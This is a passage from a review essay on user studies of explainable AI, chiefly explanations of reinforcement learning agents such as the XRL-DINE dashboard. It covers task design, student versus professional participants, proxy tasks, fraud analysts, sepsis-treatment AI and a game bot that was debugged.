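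The developer in this design is a language model, because it is far cheaper and faster than human participants. It can use the explanation method repeatedly as its hypotheses change, and in a control condition it repairs the agent without any explanation. The 2026 paper presents the design but no results. A language model might repair an agent using explanations that would confuse a person, so the researchers plan to compare language models with human participants.

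The scoring would also work for people, and it would be hard to score well by reading a chart. But a skilled programmer could find some faults in the code without understanding the agent's behaviour. The control condition should show how often that happens.

### Playing better after watching the agent

If an agent is good at a game, its explanations might teach people to play. Das, Chernova and Kim (2023) tested this in *State2Explanation* with beginners at two games. Participants played three scored games, watched an expert player with or without explanations, and played three more. The expert was a trained agent, though the researchers didn't tell participants so. The researchers measured how much participants' average reward per move changed.

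In Connect 4, players drop pieces into columns and try to get four in a row. The 75 participants were in five groups of 15. Two groups saw explanations in terms of strategy, for example that a move takes the centre and makes three in a row. The third group saw only which move the expert would make, the fourth also saw how that move's value compared with the alternatives, and the fifth saw no explanation.

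Only the strategic explanations helped. The average reward per move rose by 0.215 in the group that saw strategic explanations selected automatically by State2Explanation, and fell by 0.039 in the group without explanations. The difference is about 1.2 standard deviations, but the estimate is imprecise because each group had 15 people. Participants who saw the values did no better than those without explanations (their reward fell by 0.104), probably because a beginner can't tell from a number what is good about a move.

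In the other game, Lunar Lander, the goal is to land a spacecraft gently on a pad. Das and colleagues tested 105 people in seven groups. The agent acts many times a second, often for the same reasons, so the full explanations were long and repetitive. People who saw them did no better than those who saw none. The researchers then grouped repeated actions and left out less urgent reasons, which kept most of the information but made it easier to take in. With both changes, the average reward rose by 0.156, while without explanations it fell by 0.051, a gap of about 1.1 standard deviations.

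These are the largest effects of any study in this section, but they are weak evidence of whether participants understood the agent. In Connect 4, the reward was 10 points for a win, 5 for blocking the opponent's win, and 1 each for taking the centre and making three in a row. The explanations taught these ideas, so players who followed them could score higher without becoming much more likely to win.

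More importantly, the score doesn't depend on whether the explanations are true of the agent. State2Explanation matches each move with a sentence researchers wrote in advance about what such a move achieves. The network may have chosen the move for a different reason, but the player would still learn just as much. Someone who knows the game well could write equally good lessons without looking at the agent. Improvement is therefore a sensible test of a teaching tool but a poor test of a debugging tool.

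### Judging whether a retrained agent is better

Engineers who change a reward function and retrain the agent have to decide whether to keep the new version. *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025) turned this decision into a simple task. The agent moves around a grid, where it earns or loses points for coloured balls and should avoid lava. Participants watched it and corrected its moves. The system then searched a small set of previously trained agents for the one that best matched the corrections and offered it as an update.

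The researchers analysed the decisions of 280 people over five rounds. Most participants saw the old and new agents side by side before deciding whether to accept the update. One group saw them on the board they had just corrected, another on a random board, and a third on the board where the two agents' scores differed most. A control group simply got the new agent. An update counted as better if it scored more points on average over 18 boards.

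In the control group, 65% of the updates were improvements, so a participant who accepted every update would be right about two thirds of the time. Accuracy on the harmful updates is therefore a better test of understanding. People who saw the board with the largest difference judged 72.7% of the harmful updates correctly, compared with 42.0% for people who saw the same board again (p = 0.0002). The two groups were nearly equally accurate on helpful updates.

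Solomon and colleagues attribute the low score partly to people's tendency to assume that their feedback has helped, even though the researchers had warned them that an update could make the agent worse. Some of these participants may also have judged correctly what they saw, because an update can improve the agent's play on the board a person has just corrected and worsen it on most others. When the researchers scored the decisions on that board alone, people who had seen it again did best. They recognised 89.8% of the updates that helped there, compared with 77.7% for those who saw the board with the largest difference.

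The winning method needs the point value of each ball to find the board where the scores differ most. With those values, the system could also calculate which agent is better and tell the user. Solomon and colleagues studied updates because a reward function often fails to capture what people want, and in that case the system would be choosing the board with a faulty measure. It could instead pick boards where the two agents behave most differently, whatever the score, and let people judge which behaviour they prefer, but the study did not test this.

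### Which tasks separate good explanations from poor ones?

The task affects results at least as much as the explanation does. Differences between explanations were small when participants could answer from the rules of the game, as in the RACCER study, and when the task was so hard that hardly anyone succeeded, as when people tried to correct the crashes. The differences were about 30 percentage points in the tasks involving goal identification, harmful updates and the flaw in the Space Invaders agent. In all three, people's assumptions about how a sensible agent behaves tended to mislead them, so they needed evidence about the particular agent they were judging.

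But those large gaps also depend on how closely the explanation fits the question. A video of an agent chasing ghosts nearly reveals its goal, and the board with the largest difference nearly reveals which agent scores better. Videos are therefore not necessarily the best explanations in general. A video would probably do little to help the engineer who wants to know whether rent or waiting times made the web shop's agent remove a server.

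The findings don't agree well across tasks, even for the same people. In the RACCER study, the explanations that led to better predictions didn't help anyone choose the right agent. Anderson and colleagues found a benefit in people's descriptions but not in their predictions. In the study of updates, the best way to show a change depended on whether the question was about one board or many. Counterfactuals helped a lot with the blind Space Invaders agent, a little with the dragon and not at all with the crashes. Saliency maps seem to have helped when combined with reward bars in the strategy game, but they misled people about Ms Pac-Man's goals. The studies used different agents, games and versions of each method, so it is impossible to say how much of the disagreement is due to the task. Gyevnar and Towers call for shared benchmarks for this reason.

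There is more agreement that participants' opinions don't reliably predict their performance. The table compares participants' performance with their opinions of the explanations or of themselves.

| Study and task | Results | Opinions |
|---|---|---|
| Madumal and colleagues, next action | 68% with causal explanations, 53% with none | Causal explanations more sufficient in detail, but no significant difference in how well people felt they understood |
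| Gajcin and Dusparic, next action | 76% with RACCER, 71% with GANterfactual-RL | RACCER more useful, detailed and complete |
| Gajcin and Dusparic, choosing an agent | 53% with RACCER, 59% with GANterfactual-RL | The same ratings as above |
| Towers and colleagues, goal | 53% with a video, 29% with the next action | Slightly higher ratings for the video (for understanding, 3.6 and 3.5 out of 5) |
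| Gajcin and Dusparic, faulty action in a crash | 43% with full counterfactuals, 42% with partial ones | Full counterfactuals more useful, and people more confident |
| Das and colleagues, Connect 4 | Reward up 0.22 with explanations, down 0.04 without | People in every group believed they had improved |
| Solomon and colleagues, harmful updates | 73% with the most different board, 42% with the same board | No significant difference in satisfaction |

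Participants sometimes gave higher ratings to the explanation that worked better. In the Ms Pac-Man study, the video came first in both accuracy and ratings, but the reward forecast was rated last despite coming second in accuracy. StarCraft participants found the causal explanations more complete, sufficient and satisfying than those from the older method. RACCER's higher ratings matched its results on predictions but not on choosing an agent, and people preferred the full counterfactuals of crashes although these didn't help them with new crashes. Participants' confidence didn't always match their accuracy either. They were confident or very confident in nearly half of their answers about saliency maps, but only 24% of those answers were right. According to Towers and colleagues, participants in two earlier studies of agents with different rewards also did poorly but were highly confident.

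This supports Gyevnar and Towers on the need for objective measures. They still want researchers to collect opinions, because people may refuse to use a tool they dislike and an explanation that makes them confidently wrong can be worse than none. Objective scores can also mislead. The number of correct predictions or points in Connect 4 doesn't show whether people succeeded by understanding the agent, knowing the game or spotting a minus sign.

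## Can software engineers stand in for the people who will use the explanations?

People bring different knowledge to such tasks, so an explanation may produce different results with different participants. Researchers who study game-playing agents often recruit members of the public. Metzger and colleagues recruited software engineers, and since XRL-DINE is a tool for software engineers, their participants should be much more like its eventual users. How similar they are depends on what those users need to know besides software.

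### Three kinds of expertise

Suppose the web shop is slow every evening and an engineer opens a dashboard to find out why. Expertise in software helps the engineer read charts and logs and test one possible cause at a time. Expertise in reinforcement learning helps them think of possible causes, such as a discount factor so low that the agent ignores a rush ten minutes away. Judging whether the agent is doing anything wrong requires expertise in the application, because it depends on whether the shop's owner would rather pay for another server or let customers wait.

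Wu, Yan and colleagues (2022), in *Decisions that Explain Themselves*, interviewed ten practitioners who often use explanations of reinforcement learning agents, in fields including recommender systems, wind farms and self-driving cars. One of them worked on a car that kept colliding with others in roundabouts. The explanations showed that the agent treated a roundabout as an intersection and couldn't find the traffic lights, so the practitioner's team designed a separate module for roundabouts. Any driver could have seen the mistake from the explanation, but designing the module took someone who builds such agents. Another practitioner found it difficult to tell whether a strange decision was bad or was correct but sophisticated, and knowing how to program does little to help with that judgment.

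Metzger and colleagues argued that their participants didn't have to be experts in the study's fields because the tasks were simplified. This is reasonable for the eight questions, since the questionnaire supplied the necessary background. Engineers who debug an agent need to know more, but how much more varies. Someone who wrote the reward function probably knows more about reinforcement learning than most programmers, while a programmer who takes over the agent from a colleague may know very little. The study represents the second kind of engineer quite well.

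People other than engineers might also need explanations. Metzger and colleagues write in the abstract of their 2024 article that deep RL makes it difficult for companies to comply with the law and for users to trust the system. A compliance officer would have different questions from an engineer and might never have seen a chart of server loads. The engineers' scores provide little evidence about how well compliance officers or users would do.

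### Mostly students and researchers

Judging from the percentages in the preprint, the 54 participants in 2023 included 9 bachelor's students, 15 master's students, 20 researchers and 6 people from industry. The other four preferred not to give their job. Nearly half of the people whom Metzger and colleagues call software engineers were therefore students, and more than half were in their twenties.

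This is normal for the field. According to *Towards a Methodology for Participant Selection in Software Engineering Experiments* (2021), most software engineering experiments use convenience samples, meaning whoever the researchers can easily reach. In one of the *Four Commentaries on the Use of Students and Professionals in Empirical Software Engineering Experiments* (Feldt, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2018), Sjøberg and Bergersen counted the participants in recent experiments in three leading journals and found that 139 of 1,752, or 8%, were professionals. The share from industry in the XRL-DINE study was slightly higher, at 11%.

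Metzger and colleagues describe their participants as a cross-section of typical software engineering personnel. That is generous for a group with six people from industry, and the job titles also don't show how much relevant experience each person had. Some of the students may have had part-time jobs as programmers. Some of the researchers may have specialised in adaptive systems or reinforcement learning. This is quite likely because one of the study's researchers invited everyone personally. The participants may therefore have known more than a typical engineer about how such agents learn, and less about running a real system. It is hard to say whether this made their scores too high or too low.

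The participants rated their own experience on a four-point scale from none to high, and these ratings are more useful than their job titles. Metzger and colleagues don't report whether scores differed by rating, but they have published the study's data, so other researchers could check. If people with no experience of reinforcement learning did as well as those with a lot, this would directly support recruiting non-experts. If the high scores came mostly from people who knew cloud computing, some of the answers probably came from general knowledge about servers. The ratings for XRL-DINE would also show how many participants had used the dashboard before.

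Metzger and colleagues compared performance by degree and by job and found no significant differences. They correctly conclude that their data doesn't show whether degree or job affects performance. A result like this is evidence that groups perform alike only if the study was large enough to detect a difference that matters. If people in industry typically got seven of the eight tasks right and academics got six, with a standard deviation of two tasks in each group, comparing the 6 people in industry with the 44 academics would find a significant difference only about one time in five. Comparing the 24 students with the 20 researchers would be more likely to detect a one-task difference, but would still miss it about six times in ten.

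A degree is also a poor measure of expertise in reinforcement learning. A master's student may have spent a year training agents, which someone with a doctorate in databases may never have done.

In the abstract of their 2024 article, Metzger and colleagues describe all 73 participants as software engineers and give no breakdown. They used the same term for the students and researchers in 2023. If the 73 include the original 54, professionals would make up only about a third of the group even if the other 19 all came from industry. An entirely new sample could have a very different makeup.

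### When students and professionals perform alike

*Are students representatives of professionals in software engineering experiments?* (Salman, Tosun Misirli and Juristo, 2015) reports two experiments that tested whether students can replace professionals in studies of test-driven development, in which programmers write the tests before the code. When the professionals used their traditional approach, they wrote larger but less complex methods (the units that make up a program) than the students did. When both groups tried test-driven development for the first time, they performed similarly.

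This result is encouraging for the XRL-DINE study, because the dashboard was probably new to most participants. But it comes from only 14 graduate students and 21 professionals. Salman and colleagues compared their code on 20 measures of quality. With the traditional approach, the groups differed significantly on 15 measures, but the professionals had all worked on one program while the students had worked on four. When the researchers compared only code for the same program, the groups differed on one measure. In the two test-driven sessions, the same restriction reduced the number of differences from 12 to 0 and from 7 to 3. The program therefore seems to have mattered more than whether a student or a professional wrote it. But these narrower comparisons included only about five to seven students each, so they could easily have missed large differences.

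Students sometimes do better than professionals. Romano, Sferratore and Scanniello (2025), in *Further Evidence on a Controversial Topic about Human-Based Experiments*, compared how well 62 undergraduates and 42 professionals fixed bugs in the same Java version of Pac-Man. On average, the students fixed 55% of the bugs and the professionals fixed 28%.

The conditions favoured the students. They had attended two training sessions and had already fixed bugs in other programs for the study, whereas the professionals got no training. The students had 40 uninterrupted minutes for four bugs, while the professionals had 45 minutes for six and were interrupted three times by the researchers with fake messages from a customer or manager asking about progress. The percentages also exaggerate the gap, because the average student fixed 2.2 of four bugs and the average professional 1.7 of six.

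The professionals worked at three offices, and those at one office did not differ significantly from the students. These 11 people had the least experience, averaging about 2.5 years compared with 6.7 and 10.1 years at the other two offices, and the highest share of master's degrees. Romano and colleagues argue that realistic conditions are more important than professional participants. They can't establish this from their data, because the students and professionals also worked under different conditions. Testing it would require interrupting some of the students and letting some of the professionals work uninterrupted.

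Sjøberg and Bergersen argue that such comparisons disagree because the skills of students and professionals overlap, so a small convenience sample may well contain strong students and weak professionals. They still expect students to be less skilled on average, because people improve with practice. The researchers on the other side of the debate object that the argument's skill curves for students are hypothetical. They add that professionals can't always represent one another either, since someone who writes low-level code may be a poor stand-in for a software architect at the same company.

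Both sides agree that researchers should describe participants by more than their status, but it is less clear what to measure. Years of experience were only weakly related to performance in Sjøberg and Bergersen's studies, with a correlation of about 0.30, which accounts for about 9% of the variation between people. In one study, Runeson, another contributor to the debate, found that more experienced reviewers discovered fewer faults when inspecting code. Sjøberg and Bergersen recommend a short test of the relevant skill before the experiment. For XRL-DINE, such a test would have been more informative than degrees, and probably more informative than self-ratings, which depend on what each person means by "medium experience".

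### When a tool helps only some people

Feitelson (2015), in *Using Students as Experimental Subjects in Software Engineering Research*, defends student participants with a different argument. Most experiments compare two tools or methods, so students don't have to perform as well as professionals, as long as the same tool or method does better with both groups. This argument could support the 2024 XRL-DINE study, which compares people with and without the dashboard. It doesn't apply to the 76% result in the 2023 study, because everyone used the same tool, and a sample with different skills might have scored 60% or 90%.

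Even a comparison can give different results with other participants. Sjøberg and Bergersen use the term "reversal effect" for when one method is better for people at one skill level and another method is better for people at a different level. The table lists six cases in which the benefit depended on skill or experience. Sjøberg and Bergersen cite the experiments on pair programming, design patterns and control style, and Feitelson reviews the other three.

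| Method or tool | Less skilled or experienced people | More skilled or experienced people |
|---|---|---|
| Pair programming | Junior developers benefited | Senior developers did worse |
| Design patterns (standard solutions to common design problems) | Mostly harmful for students | Mostly helpful for the most experienced professionals |
| A "proper" object-oriented control style | No benefit | The best developers benefited |
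| Extra annotations on diagrams of web applications | Large benefit | Smaller benefit |
| Sequence diagrams, which show how parts of a system interact | No significant effect | Better understanding of what the system should do |
| A method of searching for defects that uses formal notation | No sign of a benefit for undergraduates | Some benefit for graduate students and practitioners |

The results for diagrams suggest why this happens. Experienced people could largely understand the web diagrams without annotations, so the annotations helped them less. Sequence diagrams seem to require knowledge that beginners lack. XRL-DINE could show both patterns, because its template sentences might mainly help newcomers, while its dominance charts might be useful only to people who understand action values. An average for a mixed group would hide these differences.

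Experience may also change how people use a tool. Feitelson describes an eye-tracking study in which programmers had to work out what a program did from its code and animations of it running. The more experienced group, with an average of about six years, read the code first, formed a hypothesis and then ran an animation to check it. The less experienced group, with about a year and a half, ran the animations to find out what the program did. Experienced engineers might likewise open XRL-DINE to check a suspicion they already have. The eight tasks could hardly have revealed this, because the researchers supplied all the questions and possible answers.

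Feitelson concludes that students are often suitable participants when a study involves basic comprehension or compares tools that don't take long to learn. XRL-DINE clearly meets the first condition but probably not the second, since many participants had trouble learning to use the dashboard.

### Expertise and explanations of agents

Researchers have much less evidence about expertise and explanations of deep RL agents. Wu and colleagues built LangXRL, which explains an agent's decisions in sentences. It finds the causes of a decision by calculating how the decision would change if the agent had not observed a particular object. Users can also edit what the agent observed and see how its behaviour changes.

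Seven developers and seven end users of their agents tested LangXRL. The developers identified 20.9% more abnormal behaviours and limitations with it than with an older explanation method. The end users worked with agents, and their performance improved by 25.1% in a driving task and 16.9% in StarCraft II. A strength of the study is that it tested each group on something it would do with an explanation. But because the tasks differed, the percentages don't show which group benefited more. Each group also had only seven people. If the developers would have found ten problems with the older method, 20.9% more is only about two, and one unusually observant person could account for that.

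The interviews by Wu and colleagues give a better idea of how expertise changes what people want from an explanation. One practitioner called explanations like "Unit A attacks because it sees Unit B" useless. A beginner still learning the rules of the game might find that sentence helpful, but for someone looking for a fault in the agent, it only repeats what is already on the screen. Beginners in a study could therefore give high marks to an explanation that developers would ignore.

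The cooking-game study, *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration*, raises the possibility that explanations don't help experts. Its 38 participants were mostly experienced gamers, who rated their familiarity with games at 8.1 out of 10 on average. Players without explanations averaged 125 points and those with explanations 114, but the difference was not significant (p = 0.136). Players who heard explanations improved the fastest, by 11.2 points per session, compared with 8.0 for those who read them and 5.4 for those who got none. These differences were not significant either (p = 0.236).

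The researchers suggest that simple explanations may not raise the peak performance of experts. This is a guess, because they had no novices to compare the gamers with, and novices might have shown the same pattern. They aimed for 30 participants because an earlier study of human-machine teams by Paleja and colleagues (2021) led them to expect large effects. With 14, 14 and 10 people in the three groups, the study was too small to detect medium effects reliably.

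Being good at a game also gives someone expertise only in the application. It doesn't teach them how reward functions work. In the StarCraft study by Madumal and colleagues, experience with the game was not associated with better predictions of the agent's actions. Knowing how people play may be little help with an agent that plays differently. None of these studies separately varied people's knowledge of software, reinforcement learning and the application, so the strongest evidence that expertise can change how much a tool helps comes from ordinary software tools.

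### Reading the dashboard and finding a fault

Students and researchers in software engineering are good participants for testing whether people can read a display. If technically trained people misunderstand the "uncertain" marker after reading its description, working engineers probably will too. Experts in reinforcement learning might be even more likely to misread it, because they may know the word's older meaning. The participants' successes are somewhat weaker evidence than their mistakes, since some of the 20 researchers may already have known a lot about reinforcement learning agents.

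The same participants can also show whether one display is better than another, as long as the advantage doesn't depend on expertise. Researchers could check whether it does by giving a short test of expertise before the main tasks. Participants could predict which of three actions the agent will take given their action values, say what might happen if the engineers doubled the weight for running costs, and judge whether a new server or a lower dimmer would relieve the system sooner. With enough people at each level, the researchers could see whether the dashboard helps those who know little about reinforcement learning as much as those who know a lot. They could also use the scores to make sure the treatment and control groups start out equally skilled.

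Participants who know neither reinforcement learning nor the business can't show how well specialists would use XRL-DINE to find real faults. Specialists would have to suspect a cause that nobody had listed for them, and decide whether a trade-off between revenue and server costs was a fault or what the owner wanted. The participants also can't say much about whether engineers would adopt the tool. Most expected it to make their job easier, but at least 24 of the 54 were students.

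Giving specialists the same eight questions would not fill this gap. Shepperd, who also contributed to the debate that Feldt and colleagues published, cites an experiment in which experts, including professional poker players, played simple strategy games in a laboratory. They behaved differently there than in their own profession. Shepperd concludes that researchers must consider whether the tasks and the setting are representative, as well as the people.

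## Does success on a simplified task predict success in real work?

Researchers can find out how much the task matters by keeping the explanations and the kind of participant the same and changing only what people do with the explanations. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) did this with an AI that judged how fatty a meal was.

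### Predicting the AI's answers or using them

Participants looked at 24 photographs of meals. For each one, a simulated AI answered whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on the plate. The researchers made it answer wrongly for six of the meals. Its explanations were either example-based, showing four photographs of meals it had categorised as similar, or rule-based, listing the main ingredients it had recognised. An attentive person could spot mistakes with either kind. For example, one list named avocado and bacon for a plate of apples and beets, and one set of photographs showed sweet potato fries when the meal was churros.

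In the simplified task, 183 people saw the explanation and the meal's true fat content, and predicted what the AI would answer. In the other experiment, 102 people decided for themselves whether the meal's fat content reached a given level. Of these, 65 saw the AI's answer with an explanation, 19 saw the answer alone and 18 had no help. Everyone who got explanations saw examples for half the meals and ingredient lists for the other half. All participants were adults in the US, recruited online.

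| Task and measure | Examples | Ingredient lists |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting: correct predictions | 64% | 64% |
| Predicting: correct when the explanation was wrong | 40% | 41% |
| Predicting: trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.55 | 3.40 |
| Predicting: would prefer this AI | 62% | 38% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Deciding: correct when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |
| Deciding: trust in the AI (out of 5) | 3.44 | 3.68 |
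| Deciding: preferred this AI | 37% | 63% |

People who predicted the AI's answers preferred and trusted the AI that gave examples, while people who made their own decisions preferred and trusted the one that gave ingredient lists. But the second group caught more of the AI's mistakes with examples, even though they trusted that AI less. Each of the 65 people in this group saw three mistakes with each kind of explanation. Together they caught about 123 of 195 with examples and 94 of 195 with ingredient lists (p = 0.01). Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same design and got the same main results.

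The reversal was in people's opinions. The prediction task showed no difference in performance between the explanations, which was partly right, because overall accuracy in the real decisions didn't differ significantly either. But it didn't show that one kind of explanation left people more vulnerable to the AI's mistakes, which is a serious omission when evaluating a tool meant to help people find faults.

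Both kinds of explanation helped. People without the AI were right 46% of the time, those who saw only its answers 68%, and those who also saw explanations 74%. But anyone who copied all of the AI's answers would have scored 75%.

### Why the task might change the result

Buçinca and colleagues think the difference comes from attention, since people generally avoid mental effort when they can. Someone who has to predict the AI's answer must study the explanation, because there is little else to go on, while someone deciding about a meal can glance at the AI's answer and move on. In the prediction task, participants found the ingredient lists more demanding than the examples and preferred the examples. The researchers suspect that people deciding about meals were more likely to skip over the ingredient lists, which took more effort to check and may also have made the AI look more competent.

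Buçinca and colleagues did not measure attention in either experiment, but in a third, smaller study, eleven people, mostly graduate students, made the same decisions about meals while saying their thoughts aloud. Eight preferred the examples, as people in the prediction task had. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that talking about the explanations made participants pay more attention to them, though a split of eight to three could easily be chance.

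The reversal may have another cause. Only the people predicting the AI's answers knew the true fat content, so they could judge an explanation by how well it fitted that fact. People making their own decisions needed information about the food, which a list of ingredients supplies directly. One of the eleven said that if the AI recognised steak, it probably knew more about the fat in steak than they did. If so, the task would still affect which explanation people like, but not because it forces them to pay attention.

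The XRL-DINE study also directed participants' attention to the explanations, because its questions sent them to the dashboard. In real work, an engineer with a slow web shop can close the dashboard after a minute, raise the reward for fast pages and retrain the agent to see if that helps. The participants' score of 76% doesn't show how often engineers would choose to use the dashboard.

However, an AI that labels photographs is much simpler than a deep RL agent. Each meal was a separate case, so participants didn't have to work out how one decision affected the next. Participants in both experiments were also lay people, so the comparison tests the effect of changing the task but not of replacing lay people with experts. Even the more realistic task was an online exercise in which participants' decisions didn't affect what anyone ate.

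### Fraud analysts doing their own job

Experiments with practising experts, known as application-grounded evaluations, come closer to real work, but their results can also depend on details of the task. One online retailer uses a model to score purchases for fraud risk. The system automatically approves low-risk purchases and rejects high-risk ones, and analysts decide on most of the rest. In *How can I choose an explainer?*, three professional analysts reviewed past purchases using the purchase data alone, the data and the model's score, or the data, the score and an explanation. The explanation listed the six features that most affected the score, according to one of three common methods.

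In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues repeated the experiment with the same analysts and made it more like their job. They reduced the share of fraudulent purchases in the sample from half to the actual rate of 15%. Analysts could now pass a suspicious purchase to a senior colleague, as they normally would. The researchers also added two kinds of fake explanation, one listing random features and the other listing irrelevant ones, such as the last two digits of an internet address.

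Perhaps most importantly, they measured money as well as accuracy. They estimated that a missed fraud costs the retailer three times the value of the purchase. Blocking an honest customer costs 0.8 times the value, because there is a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing future business worth three times as much. With these estimates, the share of possible revenue that wrong decisions cost the retailer is

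regret = (3F + 0.8B) / 4L

F is the value of the frauds that analysts approved, B is the value of the honest purchases they blocked, and L is the value of all honest purchases. The factor of 4 includes each sale once, plus the customer's expected future business.

This measure and accuracy can rank performance in opposite orders. An analyst who approved everything would be right 85% of the time, which is better than the analysts did in any condition. But if fraudulent purchases were as large as honest ones on average, that analyst's regret would be (3 × 15) / (4 × 85), or about 13%, which is worse than the analysts' regret in any condition.

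| What the analysts saw | Accuracy, earlier study | Accuracy, new study | Regret, new study | Seconds per decision, new study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchase data | 62% | 77% | 9.5% | 79 |
| Data and score | 51% | 82% | 8.9% | 51 |
| Data, score and explanation | 57–60% | 81–83% | 9.7–11.6% | 58–67 |
| Data, score and random features | – | 83% | 9.0% | 56 |
| Data, score and irrelevant features | – | 81% | 9.7% | 62 |

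The explanations did not significantly improve the analysts' decisions compared with the score alone, and they made the analysts slower (p = 0.03 for the three methods together). The fake explanations worked about as well as the real ones.

*How can I choose an explainer?* reports no significant difference in accuracy between the score alone and any of the explanations, although Amarasinghe and colleagues write that the earlier researchers had reported a significant gain from explanations. The clearest change was in the effect of the model's score, which lowered accuracy in the first experiment and raised it in the second, which had a more realistic design. Neither experiment showed that explanations made the analysts more accurate.

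The new experiment could have missed a moderate effect. Each condition had 500 purchases, of which about 75 were fraudulent. Analysts caught 49% of the frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with explanations, a difference of only six to eight frauds. They also worked through the conditions in a fixed order, so practice may have affected the results. In interviews, they said they normally get feedback on their mistakes, which might teach them over time when an explanation is worth reading.

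### Doctors advised by a reinforcement learning system

Doctors have tested explanations of the AI Clinician, which, unlike the fraud classifier, learned by reinforcement learning. It suggests doses of intravenous fluid and of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure, for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It learned from hospital records, sorts patients into 750 states and chooses among 25 combinations of doses. There are few enough states and actions to store their values in a table, so this isn't deep RL, but like the agent in the XRL-DINE study, it learns action values for a series of decisions that affect one another.

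Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, had 86 intensive care doctors prescribe for patients from these records. Seeing the system's suggestion shifted the doctors' fluid doses by an average of 90 millilitres per hour from what other doctors prescribed for the same patient without help. When the doctors also saw an explanation, the shift was 85 millilitres per hour, so the explanation added no influence. It listed the five features on which the patient most resembled a typical patient in the same state, which may show why the system grouped the patient as it did but not why the dose is a good one. An explanation that compared the expected results of different doses might have had more effect.

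Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues (2023), in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate*, tested such a comparison, among other displays, with 24 intensive care clinicians. They chose cases in which the AI Clinician disagreed with what most clinicians had done. Participants' choices matched the system's about 42% of the time when they saw its suggestion, with or without an explanation, and 33% of the time when they didn't see it. Twelve participants took what the researchers call a negotiating approach. For example, they might accept the suggested fluid but wait a few hours before giving the vasopressor. A question with one correct answer doesn't let participants accept part of a suggestion in this way. An engineer might also accept only part of what a dashboard suggests, for instance by changing a reward weight less than the charts seem to indicate.

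Agreement is an awkward measure of success because nobody knows the best treatment for these patients. A good explanation should make doctors follow good advice more often and bad advice less often, which could leave average agreement unchanged. In *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care*, Festor, Nagendran and colleagues (2025) therefore included some deliberately dangerous advice, with doses far too high or too low. They tested 38 doctors in a simulated ward, with a mannequin as the patient and a researcher playing the nurse. The doctors said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

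This is encouraging for human oversight, but it doesn't show that explanations helped, because every doctor saw four kinds of explanation on the screen and the extreme doses might have been obvious without them. Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI*, analysed the gaze of 19 of these doctors. The doctors' eyes rested on the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was unsafe, mostly because they looked more at the recommendation itself. They did not clearly look more at the explanations. The study had too few participants to be sure, but doctors may have recognised suspicious advice and rarely turned to the explanations to check it, which would fit Buçinca and colleagues' account of attention.

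A much larger experiment suggests that giving experts more room to reason doesn't always improve their decisions. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) gave 228 US critical care physicians one of three kinds of advice on six difficult treatment decisions. Physicians chose the best treatment 56.3% of the time with simple recommendations and 42.9% of the time with a less prescriptive kind of advice. Always following the simple recommendations would have produced the best choice only 31.8% of the time, and the researchers think that a weak recommendation prompted physicians to reconsider their own assessment. An exercise that only tested whether physicians understood the advice could easily have missed this effect.

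These results show that explanations can fail to change expert decisions. But none of these experts also did a matching simplified task, so the results don't show whether one would have predicted the failure.

### Do ratings and trust predict performance?

Participants' opinions would be an easy substitute for both kinds of test if they predicted how well people work with an explanation. In the experiments with meals, they did so only in part. People trusted the AI more with explanations than without them (3.56 against 3.17 out of 5), and they also made better decisions with them. But of the two kinds of explanation, they gave higher ratings to the one with which they made worse decisions.

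Explanations made the fraud analysts more confident but did not improve their decisions. The analysts were sure of 24% of their decisions with only the score, and of 27% to 36% when they also had an explanation. They gave the fake explanations low ratings, so they could evidently tell that something was wrong with them, but they decided about as well with the explanations they disliked as with the others.

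Doctors' opinions of explanations were no better at predicting what they did. In the 2023 experiment by Nagendran and colleagues, doctors who rated the explanations as more useful did not follow the explained suggestions more closely. In the eye-tracking study, doctors' ratings did not correlate with how often they looked at each explanation. The clinicians who tested the AI Clinician's displays rated its advice 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale when it came with a chart of important features than as plain text, but they were no more likely to follow it. These results mainly show that people don't accurately report what influences them, since following advice or looking at an explanation is not the same as deciding well.

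Trust can even be harmful. Buçinca and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were almost ten times as likely to trust a biased model when given misleading explanations as when given truthful ones that revealed the bias. A high rating is useful only if people withdraw their trust when the system is wrong. Researchers can check this by including some faulty advice, as the experiments with meals and the simulated ward did. Software engineers' favourable ratings of XRL-DINE suggest that they would be willing to try it, but are weak evidence that it would help them find more faults.

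### A game bot that attacked twice

The example closest to debugging a deep RL agent at work comes from *XRL-Bench*, which describes how engineers at the Chinese games company NetEase trained bots for the fighting game Naraka: Bladepoint. Expert players follow a basic attack immediately with a skill called ShengLong, but the bots usually attacked twice before using it. Engineers normally guess the cause of such faults, change something and retrain the bot, which is slow and depends heavily on experience.

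They used TabularSHAP, which trains a set of decision trees to imitate the bot and then calculates how much each part of the game's state contributed to an action. They began with the bot's overall behaviour. The factors that most affected its use of ShengLong, such as whether the skill was available and the player's hit points, looked sensible. Then they examined one fight in which the bot attacked at steps 10 and 11 and used ShengLong at step 12. At step 11, the bot did not use the skill mainly because the game had marked it as unavailable.

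This turned out to be a bug in the programming interface. After an attack, the software didn't register that the bot was still on the ground, so it blocked the skill. When the engineers fixed the bug, the bots learned the expert combination.

In this case, unlike in most simplified tasks, the fault was real, nobody had written a list of possible causes, and the engineers had to choose which of many moments to examine. The successful repair supports their diagnosis. The decision trees only imitate the bot, but that matters less here because the engineers confirmed the cause in the software itself.

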